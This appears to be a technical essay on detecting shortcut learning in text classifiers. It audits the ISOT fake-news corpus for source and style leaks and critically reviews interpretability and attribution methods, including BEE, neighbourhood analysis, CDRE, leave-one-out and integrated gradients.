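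Whether the problem was visible also depended on the choice of features. Watson and colleagues compared each classifier's scores on claims where a human annotator had noticed a giveaway with its scores on the remaining claims. The classifier that used three-word sequences did better on the claims with a giveaway, but the version that used single words did not. An analyst who had read only single-word weights could easily have missed the phrase "claimant failed to", because its words are unremarkable when listed separately.

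## Deleting the strongest features and retraining: an audit of a fake-news corpus

The strongest weights in a linear classifier show which words move its score most, but not how much of its accuracy depends on them. An analyst can measure this by deleting those words from the vocabulary, retraining the classifier and comparing accuracy before and after. The independent researcher Yuvraj Verma used this test to audit ISOT, a collection of real and fake news on which classifiers routinely score above 98%.

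*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* is a single-author preprint by Verma, who discloses that an AI assistant helped with the code and the prose. Verma has released the code, though, and tested it by training a classifier on randomly shuffled labels. That classifier got an AUC of 0.497, about what guessing gives, so the program itself doesn't seem to leak the answers.

### One newswire against many websites

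The corpus contains 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that Wikipedia and the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had flagged as unreliable. Most articles are about politics and date from 2016 and 2017. No publisher supplied both kinds, so a classifier can label articles correctly by recognising Reuters, without any evidence about whether a story is true.

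According to *Transforming Fake News* (Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021), the corpus's creators reported 92% accuracy with a linear classifier, and later researchers reached 99.8% by combining decision trees. The corpus is still in use, for example in the experiments of *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026). Such scores went unquestioned partly because researchers seldom tested classifiers on unfamiliar material. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on misinformation detection, found that 42% of the studies of full-length articles trained and tested their classifiers on the same topics.

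Verma reports mainly F1 and average precision, treating "fake" as the class to find. Precision P is the share of articles called fake that are fake, and recall R is the share of fake articles that the classifier finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

To calculate average precision, the program ranks all articles from the highest fake score to the lowest, calculates the precision at the position of each fake article, and averages these values. If the only two fake articles rank first and third, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. This measure does not depend on a threshold.

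### Leaks that cleaning can remove

Each article in the corpus comes with a subject field. Real articles have the value "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have one of six other values, such as "left-news" or "Middle-east". A classifier that saw only this field scored an F1 of 1.000. *FakeSwarm* (2023), which proposes another fake-news detector, reports that articles starting with "Reuters" were always real and removes the tag. But it judges the subject field useless for telling real from fake, although its lists of real and fake subjects have no value in common.

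The text itself contains two further leaks. The tag "(Reuters)", usually part of a dateline such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters)", appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Many articles, almost all of them fake, occur more than once. In an ordinary random split, 19.37% of the test documents also appeared word for word in the training data, so a classifier could label them correctly by memorizing that data.

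Verma trained logistic regression on TF-IDF values for single words and word pairs, with and without these leaks.

| Text | F1 |
|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 0.9935 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Reuters name removed | 0.9886 |
| Both removed | 0.9814 |

Removing both lowers the score by only 1.2 points. This loss and the others were measured after retraining, so they show only that a classifier of this kind can score 0.98 without the most obvious giveaway in the corpus, not how much the original classifier relied on the tag.

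### The deletion test

Verma then looked for other giveaway words in the cleaned text:

1. Train logistic regression and rank the single words by absolute weight.
2. Delete the top K words from the vocabulary, along with every word pair that contains one of them.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and measure its F1 on the test articles.
4. Repeat with a larger K.

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
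| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 50 | 0.9662 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

The first twenty words deleted were four weekdays, from "tuesday" to "friday"; seven words from political news, "america", "gop", "hillary", "minister", "obama", "republican" and "washington"; six words common on web pages, "featured", "getty", "image", "read", "video" and "watch"; and "just", "like" and "said". Many of the twenty come from publishing habits that have nothing to do with whether a story is true. Reuters attributes statements with "said" and names the day something happened. The fake articles contain leftover web page text, such as "featured image", "watch" and credits to the photo agency Getty Images.

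Verma concludes that the shortcut is a register, a whole way of writing, rather than a single token. The other results fit this. Headlines alone gave an F1 of 0.9265. A vocabulary of 5,000 features did slightly better than the usual 50,000, and 543 training articles were enough to reach 0.9334.

The deletion curve is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. After the deletions, the score was 7.4 points short of perfect, up from 1.9, so the deleted words mattered a good deal, and there is no comparison with deleting 1,000 random words of similar frequency. A slow decline also doesn't show that a cue is spurious. A sentiment classifier could probably lose "dull", "masterpiece" and many similar words and still do well, because reviewers have many other ways to praise or criticise a film. The case for a shortcut here depends on what the deleted words are and how the classifier performs when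 the source or topic changes.

### Why a diffuse cue survives

Many weak cues can add up to a strong one, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that 400 words each differ in frequency between real and fake articles by 0.2 standard deviations and vary independently. With m such words, the average scores of the two classes differ by 0.2√m standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between them gives an accuracy of Φ(0.1√m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

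| Words available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% |
| 200 | 92.1% |
| 300 | 95.8% |
| 400 | 97.7% |

Each word on its own is nearly useless, and deleting half of them lowers the score by less than six points. Real words aren't independent, which probably helps the cue survive deletion, since words that occur together carry some of the same information. Training also splits the weight among such words, so many of them rank too low for an analyst to notice.

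Masking a word class has the same problem. About half of the top twenty words are names or weekdays, which a tagger would usually mark as proper nouns. Masking proper nouns would leave "said", "video", "image" and "just", which belong to three other classes. Masking those classes too would leave hardly any text to classify.

FakeNewsNet, a corpus that consists largely of celebrity news, is different. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues trained logistic regression on its headlines in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021), and the strongest words for unreliable news included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Masking names would remove much of the signal this model used. The model reached about 78% accuracy, and a BERT model that was also given the articles reached only 81%. The paper recommends this comparison as an easy test of a dataset. If a linear model comes close to a much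 stronger one, and its top words make no sense as evidence, the labels probably correlate with something superficial. A wider survey, *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024), flags six collections of claims and six of longer texts for spurious correlations between keywords and labels.

### Training on some topics and testing on others

A classifier that has learned house style should do worse when the relationship between style and label changes. Verma trained on US politics articles from Reuters and the three largest subjects in the fake class, then tested on Reuters world news and the three remaining fake subjects. In a separate test, Verma trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones. Both tests used a linear model and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The linear model is a passive-aggressive classifier, which updates its weights only on examples that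 it gets wrong or nearly wrong. It had done best on the validation data, a part of the training pool held back for choosing between models.

| Test articles | Model | Share fake | F1 | F1 at 46.1% fake | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Linear | 46.1% | 0.9905 | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Random split | DistilBERT | 46.1% | 0.9993 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
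| New topics | Linear | 11.9% | 0.8067 | 0.9427 | 0.9475 | 0.9872 |
| New topics | DistilBERT | 11.9% | 0.2592 | 0.6886 | 0.8711 | 0.9654 |
| Later dates | Linear | 11.3% | 0.9774 | 0.9914 | 0.9964 | 0.9993 |
| Later dates | DistilBERT | 11.3% | 0.9922 | 0.9985 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |

Both models did almost as well on later articles, probably because Reuters and the websites kept the same habits over such a short period. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and the time gap between training and test articles in another news collection. Splitting the data by date would therefore not have exposed the problem, even though it seems like a realistic test of a news classifier.

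Both models' performance dropped on the new topics, DistilBERT's much more. It labeled nearly every fake article correctly but also labeled about 77% of the real ones as fake. Its F1 on validation data from the training topics had been 0.9995, so a developer would have had no warning.

#### Correcting for class proportions

Fake articles make up 46.1% of the random test set but only 11.9% of the new-topic one, and this alone lowers F1. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the exact relation. Let R be recall, A the false-alarm rate (the share of real articles called fake), and r the number of fake articles divided by the number of real ones. Then

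precision = R / (R + A/r)

F1 = 2R / (R + A/r + 1)

On the new topics, the linear model had a recall of 95.0% and a false-alarm rate of about 5.5%. At those rates, if 461 of 1,000 articles are fake, the model correctly flags 438 and wrongly flags about 29, a precision of 94%. If only 119 are fake, it correctly flags 113 and wrongly flags 48, so precision falls to 70% even though recall and the false-alarm rate are unchanged.

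Verma corrected for this by keeping all the fake test articles, drawing real ones at random until the share of fake articles was 46.1% again, and averaging F1 over 20 draws. The linear model's average was 0.9427. Putting its recall and false-alarm rate into Williams's formula gives 0.943, so the formula could have replaced the sampling. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, also found that a formula of this kind closely matches the average over many random draws.

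Since the correction brings F1 back from 0.8067 to 0.9427, Verma attributes most of the fall to the changed proportions and a badly placed threshold. But the changed proportions alone would have lowered F1 only slightly. On the random split, the linear model had a recall of 98.8% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. With those rates, F1 would have been about 0.973 when 11.9% of articles were fake, less than two points below the original score. F1 fell as far as it did because fake articles were scarce and the false-alarm rate was also almost ten times as high as on the random split. The higher false-alarm rate is a real failure of the classifier.

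The audit also wrongly treats average precision as independent of class proportions. Precision depends on them at every position in the ranking, so a random ranking gets an average precision of about 0.46 on the random split and 0.12 on the new topics. The fall from 0.9995 to 0.9475 therefore reflects both the change of topics and the smaller share of fake articles. The later-dates test is a better comparison because its share of fake articles is almost the same as in the new-topics test. The linear model scored 0.9964 there, so most of the five-point loss seems to come from the new topics.

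#### Whether a stronger model makes it worse

The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because both were tested on the same articles. Verma trained DistilBERT from five random starts. Its average precision on the new topics varied a lot (mean 0.861, standard deviation 0.057), but even the best run, at 0.923, scored below the linear model. Verma's explanation is that DistilBERT, the stronger model, learned the publishers' style more precisely and so lost more when that style stopped predicting the label.

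This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small transformer with one training recipe. Verma also gave the two models different inputs, keeping punctuation and digits for DistilBERT but removing them for the linear model, and argues that this could only have helped DistilBERT. It could also have hurt, since punctuation habits are part of house style and may not hold on another topic. When Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei trained on one corpus and tested on another, they found the opposite pattern, with transformers such as BERT achieving F1 scores up to 4.9% higher than simpler models. I would not conclude from ISOT that larger models generally depend more on shortcuts.

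The fake subjects may also differ in website or collection period, as well as in topic. The test may therefore change topic and source together, and these numbers don't show how much each contributed.

### Results on other corpora

Verma also trained the classifiers on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a set of short political statements fact-checked by PolitiFact. The AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.57 for DistilBERT, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. All three were less accurate than labeling every statement real.

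The result is dramatic but hard to interpret. The statements in LIAR average 18 words, while the articles in ISOT average 415. A politician's claim also has no dateline, photo credit or reporter's "said". A classifier that had learned something real about false news stories might also fail on such short texts.

Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, avoid the difference in length by testing on other collections of news articles. The BERT model they trained on ISOT had a macro-F1 of 0.999 on ISOT, but 0.354 on a corpus from Kaggle and 0.224 on FakeNewsNet. They conclude that the model had mainly learned to tell news sources apart, and that ISOT is unsuitable for testing whether a detector works on new data.

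The large drop needs careful interpretation because both low scores are close to what a classifier gets by giving nearly every article the same label. DistilBERT's F1 on Verma's new topics was just as poor, yet its AUC of 0.965 shows that it still ranked most fake articles above most real ones. Kishi and colleagues report no AUC, so their model may also have kept some ability to rank articles. They also don't mention removing the Reuters tag. A model that had learned to label every article without that tag as fake would do very badly on the other corpora, which would be a much simpler explanation for the drop than style.

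### Recognising the publisher

The most direct evidence that a news classifier can succeed by recognising publishers comes from a different collection, NELA, in which every article takes the reliability label of its website. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues compared a random split, where the same websites appear in training and test data, with a split that kept the websites apart. Using the random split, they then shuffled the labels among the websites, so that a label no longer indicated reliability and a model could succeed only by learning which website had which label.

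| Model and input | Random split | New websites | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, headline | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, headline | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

RoBERTa was right 95% of the time with meaningless labels, only two points less than with the real ones. This doesn't prove that the model trained on real labels worked the same way, but its 17-point fall in accuracy on new websites suggests that it largely did. The size of that fall is uncertain, because RoBERTa's accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90% over five random divisions of the websites. Accuracy was higher for websites whose articles resembled those of a training website with the same label.

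Keeping websites separate between training and test data is a practical way to fix the evaluation for NELA, but it isn't possible in ISOT, where all the real news comes from Reuters. Scoring subgroups separately doesn't help either, because ISOT has no false stories published by Reuters, the subgroup that matters most. A classifier that judges truth and one that recognises Reuters would get the same score on the corpus, so nothing in training favours the harder task of judging truth. Verma suggests building corpora in which each publisher supplies both true and false articles, for example by pairing an outlet's retracted stories with others it published on the same topic.

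## Why a neural network's weights cannot be read as a word list

The deletion test on the fake-news corpus began with a list of words sorted by weight. Verma could make that list for logistic regression but not for DistilBERT, the neural model in the same audit. DistilBERT has tens of millions of weights, but no single weight for "said" or "featured", because a word's effect depends on the words around it. The weights that produce the final score also multiply numbers that don't stand for words.

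### One word in two contexts

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) describes the main parts of a transformer, the type of network that includes BERT and DistilBERT. A sentiment classifier of this type might receive the sentence "The director is no Spielberg".

1. An embedding matrix, a table with one list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, supplies each token's starting list. "Spielberg" gets the same list in every text, or several lists if the program splits the name into pieces.
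2. An attention module adds context. For each token, it calculates how much to take from every token in the text and adds a mixture in those proportions. The list for "Spielberg" now also carries information about "no".
3. A feed-forward module processes each token's list separately. It calculates many weighted sums of the numbers and passes each sum through an activation function, such as max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero. It then adds a weighted combination of the results to the list.
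4. The following layers repeat attention and feed-forward processing with weights of their own.
5. A final linear layer takes one list h for the whole text, often the average over its tokens, and calculates the score w · h + b. The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

The embedding matrix holds separate numbers for "Spielberg", but they are only the input to the rest of the network. A toy network with invented weights shows why they can't be converted into one weight. Let s be 1 if a text contains "Spielberg" and 0 otherwise, and let n be 1 if it contains "no" and 0 otherwise.

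u₁ = max(0, s − 2n)

u₂ = max(0, s + n − 1)

f = 1.3u₁ − 1.5u₂

| The text contains | u₁ | u₂ | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Spielberg" only | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| "no" only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |

Adding "Spielberg" raises the network's score by 1.3 in a text without "no" and lowers it by 1.5 in a text that contains "no". In a linear classifier that counts single words, adding the word must change both scores by the same amount. Averaging the two effects doesn't help much, because the average depends on how many texts contain "no", even when the network stays the same. If one text in ten contains "no", the average effect is 1.02, and if half of them do, it is −0.1.

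A linear classifier could handle this case with an extra feature for the pair "no Spielberg". A transformer learns such combinations during training, from words that may be far apart, but doesn't store them in a table. Attribution methods therefore usually score the words of one text at a time.

### Rotating the final layer

The weights in the last step, w · h + b, cannot be read as a word list either, although the step looks like the linear classifier of the earlier sections. The entries of h, its coordinates, do not correspond to particular words, and many choices of coordinates, each with its own weights, give the same score.

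Let R be a rotation matrix, which turns a list of numbers as if it were an arrow in space, without changing its length. Such a matrix satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged. Rotating both w and h gives

(Rw) · (Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = wᵀh = w · h

If w = (2, 0) and h = (0.5, 3), the score without b is 1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives Rw = (1.41, 1.41) and Rh = (−1.77, 2.47), and the score is still 1. Only the first coordinate has any weight before the rotation, but both have the same weight after it. An analyst who sorted the coordinates by weight would describe the two versions differently, although they give every text the same score.

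The same algebra holds for word counts, but the vocabulary fixes what each coordinate means before training starts. If someone rotated the counts for "Spielberg" and "dull" into two mixtures, the analyst would still know what each mixture contained. Nobody assigned meanings to the coordinates of h in advance, so the analyst has no original coordinates to convert back to.

Rotation leaves lengths and angles unchanged, so an analyst can still compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The methods below all rely on such comparisons.

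### Where particular coordinates matter

The argument fails wherever the network treats each coordinate separately, as an activation function does. Applying max(0, z) to (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which the same 45-degree rotation moves to (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which max(0, z) leaves unchanged. The results differ, so rotating the inputs of an activation function changes what the network computes.

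The individual units inside a feed-forward module are therefore a natural place to look for meaning. In the usual BERT classifier, an activation function also acts just before the final weights, so the coordinates there can't be rotated freely either. Common training algorithms may also favour some coordinates, because they adjust the step size separately for each weight.

But even a fixed coordinate has no label for what it represents. A single unit may respond to directors' names, complaints about sound quality and closing brackets. Sparse features are directions that people can often describe, but they need not align with any single unit.

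### Translating weights into words

If the entries of w aren't labeled with words, an analyst can still compare w with the embeddings of known tokens. Dar and colleagues take the dot product of a weight vector v with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, then read the tokens with the highest results. These tokens don't depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating v and the embeddings together leaves every dot product unchanged.

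Dar and colleagues mostly used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After fine-tuning it on film reviews, or training it further on them, they translated the changes in its weights and got words that describe feelings about films. This suggests that some weights can be read, but the translation is approximate because it leaves out some of the network's operations, including the one that rescales each list between modules. The theory also assumes that the network turns its last list into words by a linear step. GPT-2 does this, but BERT and RoBERTa put an activation function in between. Also, a word list for one set of weights among thousands doesn't show how much that set affects the score.

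Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, designed a method called BEE to find shortcuts this way. It keeps a pretrained embedding model fixed and trains only a linear layer on top, with one list of weights per class.

1. Set the starting weights of each class to the embedding of its name, such as "offensive".
2. Train the linear layer on the labelled data.
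3. Extract short phrases from the training texts, and remove those related to the classes with a language model and a dictionary of word relations.
4. Embed each remaining phrase c and score it for each class k.
5. Keep the highest-scoring phrases, with a cut-off where the sorted scores level off.

The score is

s(k, c) = w_k · M(c) − min over k′ of w_k′ · M(c)

where w_k is the trained weights of class k and M(c) is the embedding of the phrase. It is high if the phrase points towards one class and away from at least one other. Păduraru and colleagues present BEE as a way to follow the drift of the weights during training, but the score never subtracts the starting weights. For comments labelled "offensive", the top phrases were "hypocrisy", "troll", "silly" and "hate". "Hate" may have been close to "offensive" before training began. Replacing w_k in the score with its change during training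 would separate the two explanations. "Hate" and "troll" are also poor examples of spurious cues, since they have a lot to do with whether a comment is offensive.

Some of the evidence for BEE comes from images. BEE linked the class "fire truck" to firemen, so the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second, and called 93.4% of the second set fire trucks. Fully trained image networks made the same kind of mistake to different degrees. One version of ResNet-50, a standard image network, recognised 30.1% of the peafowl next to firemen, and another recognised 80.1%.

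The tests on text are fewer and show smaller effects. In notes on chest X-rays, BEE linked "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note raised the classifier's accuracy on "no finding" notes by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on notes with a finding by 2.2. This directly tests whether the classifier relies on the phrase, but Păduraru and colleagues report no comparison with another harmless phrase.

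They also trained a classifier on CivilComments after removing the groups of comments that went against a known correlation. Worst-group accuracy rose from 18.6% to 31.3% when they penalised differences between the classes' weights along the phrases that BEE had found, but only to 19.1% with randomly chosen phrases. The comparison with random phrases makes this the better evidence that the method finds something relevant in text. But the embedding model stayed fixed in all the text experiments, so they do not show that BEE can name a text classifier's shortcuts when training has changed every layer. BEE can also only find cues that someone can phrase and that the embedding model preserves, so it might miss a pattern in punctuation.

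### Words that move during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the whole network also changes the positions of the words, so an analyst can check which words a suspected shortcut word ends up close to. *Embedding Comparator* (2019), which presents a tool for comparing two sets of word embeddings, gives an early example. Before training on film reviews, "bore" was closest to "carrying" and "containing". Afterwards it was closest to "boredom", "boring" and "dull", as one would want. "Generous" unexpectedly became more negative.

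Chew, Lin and colleagues applied the idea to shortcuts in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023). Before and after fine-tuning RoBERTa, they gave it one word with no context, averaged the activations of its last layer, and found the tokens with the most similar activations. To plant a shortcut, they filtered Amazon reviews so that every review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards, they included "disappointing", "flawed" and "wasted", and "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable".

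They turn this movement into a score:

(1/K) Σ | f*(neighbour i before) − f*(neighbour i after) |

Here f* is the probability of a positive label from a reference classifier trained on unfiltered reviews, and K is 100. "Movie" scored 67.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, and "film", which they had not tied to a label, scored 0.03. When they trained RoBERTa on unfiltered reviews, "movie" scored only 0.09.

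On ordinary data, nobody has a reference classifier known to be free of the shortcut, so Chew and colleagues used the suspect classifier itself as f*. In a set of film-review sentences, "spielberg" moved from near names such as "spiegel" and "goldberg" to near words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable". But when three annotators checked the 50 highest-scoring tokens, a majority judged only 53% of them spurious for film reviews, 43% for toxic comments and 40% for Amazon reviews. The tokens they judged spurious for film reviews included "not", which a sentiment classifier needs. The score detects a change in a word's associations, and learning the task properly also changes those associations, as "bore" shows.

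A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Chew and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with methods that limit how far the network can change. The last column gives accuracy on reviews that contain a planted word but lack the planted link between that word and the label.

| Training | Accuracy, filtered reviews | Accuracy, planted words misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
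| Only the final layer trained | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered reviews | 94.8% | 95.6% |

Limiting the change helped a lot, which supports the idea that the shortcut forms partly by moving "movie" towards negative words. But when only the final layer could change, no word could move, so every score was zero. Accuracy still fell by 12 points, presumably because the final layer had learned to use a direction in the original activations that separated "book" from "movie".

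### Two cues that always coincide

None of these methods predicts which cue a classifier will pick up when several are available. A 2026 experiment studied this question with pairs drawn from 37 features that a text either has or lacks, such as Spanish, computer code, capital letters, hedging, lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken claim). The researchers trained classifiers on data in which two features always coincided. For example, one class contained Spanish texts with code and the other contained English prose. Either feature was enough for a perfect score, so the researchers tested the classifiers on English code and Spanish prose to find out which feature they had used.

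They could build 663 such pairs and trained on each in both orientations, for instance also pairing English with code, for a total of 1,326 contests. They mainly either fine-tuned the whole of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, or trained a probe, a small linear classifier, on its activations averaged over the text.

The outcome of each contest is a difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The researchers gave every feature A a single number, its strength s_A, so that

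average log-odds in favour of A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

As with chess ratings, the gap between two features' strengths predicts which one wins. When the strengths were fitted without one pair, they predicted that pair's winner correctly 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning. Both features in the omitted pair had already competed against others, so these results don't show that the strength of a new feature can be predicted.

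A text's language and spellings such as "h3ll0" were among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. One test pitted emotional tone against lying. For an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, the classifier gave odds of about 270 to 1 that it belonged with the unemotional, truthful texts. If a developer's examples of lies happen to be more emotional than the truthful texts, a classifier meant to detect lies could therefore end up detecting emotion.

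For probes, the researchers can partly explain the strengths. Let a be half the difference between the average activations of texts with and without feature A, and b the same for B. A probe trained on texts where the two coincide points roughly along a + b. A test text with A but not B lies at about a − b from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

A probe on a fixed model relies more on the feature that changes the model's average activations more. The size of this change explained the results of fine-tuning much less well, and feature strengths under the two methods agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.63). A probe can therefore use a different cue than the fine-tuned model does, even when both are trained on the same texts, so BEE's results for text may not carry over to fully fine-tuned classifiers. Telling the model in the prompt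 which feature to use usually moved fine-tuning towards that feature but hardly affected the probes.

An AI system carried out most of the experiments, nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the researchers rate the rigour as slightly below that of an interim report from a research training programme. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but give the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the test passages, which language models wrote and checked. Two features also rarely coincide perfectly in real data, and the researchers found that adding counterexamples could shift a classifier towards the weaker feature.

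### Measuring entanglement between label and shortcut

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a way to tell during training whether a known cue is becoming harmful. The paper, from a student workshop, trains two probes at each layer of a network. One predicts the label and the other predicts whether the cue is present. With w_c and w_s as their weights,

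CDRE = | w_c · w_s | / ( |w_c| |w_s| )

Correlation-dependent representational entanglement (CDRE) is the absolute cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, so rotating the activations and both directions together doesn't change it. Singh proposes that a network can store a cue harmlessly if the cue's direction is at right angles to the label's, and that the cue becomes harmful when the two directions line up.

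Singh fine-tuned two language models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on three shortcuts. In the first, negative film-review sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the second, "Speaker 1:" was added to positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" to negative ones. The third was word overlap between the two sentences in each MNLI example. The table shows the results when the cue agreed with the label in 99% of the training examples. The gap is accuracy on test data where the cue always agrees with the label, minus accuracy on data where it carries no information about the label. The CDRE values are approximate readings from Singh's plots for the deeper layers.

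| Shortcut | Model | Gap in accuracy | CDRE during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 51 points | 0.26–0.28 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 39 points | 0.31–0.34 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 30 points | 0.09–0.15 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 15 points | 0.08–0.14 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 15 points | 0.10–0.15 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 14 points | 0.06–0.11 |

Singh concludes that CDRE reliably signals harmful reliance, and classes capitals and word overlap as entangled cues and the speaker prefix as a separate, harmless one. Only the results for capitals fit this account. CDRE was no higher for word overlap than for the prefix, and the prefix did at least as much damage as word overlap, with Llama losing 30 points.

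CDRE can be zero even when a classifier decides mostly by the prefix, because CDRE doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, one for sentiment and one for the prefix. The probes then point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so CDRE is zero even if the classifier's weights are (0.2, 1). For the film-review sentences, Singh also fitted the probes on only 100 examples, far fewer than the activations have coordinates. Many different directions can separate so few examples, so the angle between the probes is uncertain.

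Singh then added a penalty to training that discourages the two directions from lining up. Accuracy on data without the shortcut rose in all four experiments with capitals and word overlap, and hardly changed with the speaker prefix. Each of the four gains is exactly 10.0 points, across two models and two tasks. Such a coincidence is very unlikely, and the paper doesn't comment on it. The gains would otherwise be good support for the theory. The paper labels its plots of repeated runs "illustrative", so they don't show whether the gains are real. Someone else would need to reproduce them before a developer relied on the penalty.

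## Attributing a neural prediction to input words

A neural classifier has no fixed weight for "Spielberg", but an analyst can still estimate how much the name contributed to the classifier's output for one review. Attribution methods do this by giving every token in the text a score. The analyst can then average these scores over many texts to rank words, much as one would rank them by their weights in a linear classifier. However, the methods define "contributed" differently, and their scores can conflict even for a network with two input words.

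The toy network described earlier, for example, gives a score of 1.3 to a text that contains "Spielberg" but not "no", and a score of 0 to a text without "Spielberg", whether or not it contains "no". "The director is no Spielberg" contains both words and gets −1.5.

### Removing one word at a time

Leave-one-out deletes or masks one word, runs the classifier again and records the change:

attribution of w = f(x) − f(x without w)

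In the toy network, removing "Spielberg" raises the score from −1.5 to 0, so the name's attribution is −1.5. Removing "no" instead raises the score from −1.5 to 1.3, so the attribution of "no" is −2.8. The two attributions add up to −4.3, although the sentence scores only 1.5 below an empty text, because each includes the whole effect of combining the two words. Attributions can also be too small when two words have the same effect. If either "masterpiece" or "brilliant" is enough for a confident favourable label, removing just one changes little, so both seem unimportant.

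Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, turned leave-one-out into a ranked list for film reviews. With S = −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label, their score for a word is the average of

(S without the word − S) / S

over all test texts that contain the word. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its reported scores fit this order.) For a network that reads text in both directions, the top words were "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful".

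Dividing by S inflates the scores of confident models. A fall in p from 0.99 to 0.59 gives a score over 50, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.20 gives about 2. This may partly explain why "masterpiece" scored 104 for the two-way network and 32 for a weaker one-way version. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the better network's sensitivity to sentiment words.

The score also depends on the correct label. If "Spielberg" pushes a network towards a favourable prediction, the name gets a positive score in favourable reviews and a negative one in unfavourable reviews, and these scores can cancel out when averaged. An analyst looking for shortcuts should therefore measure the change in the score of one fixed label. Negative scores are still useful for finding errors. One of the most misleading words was "skip", in a review where the critic told readers to skip work to see the film.

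### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each input number, that give how fast the score changes as that number increases. A linear classifier's gradient is its weights, so the gradient is a natural substitute for those weights when the classifier is a neural network. But a slope describes only the effect of tiny changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1, yet the slope at x = 2 is zero because f stops rising at x = 1.

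Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole rise in f. For text, x_i is one entry of a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum over its entries. The attributions of all tokens add up to f(x) − f(x′). A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′).

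In the toy network, both words grow from 0 to 1 together along the line. The score stays at 0 until both are half present and then falls to −1.5, so each word gets −0.75. The line never passes through a text that has "Spielberg" but not "no", so the score of 1.3 for the name alone doesn't affect the result. Half-present words are also unfamiliar input, like the placeholders in masked text.

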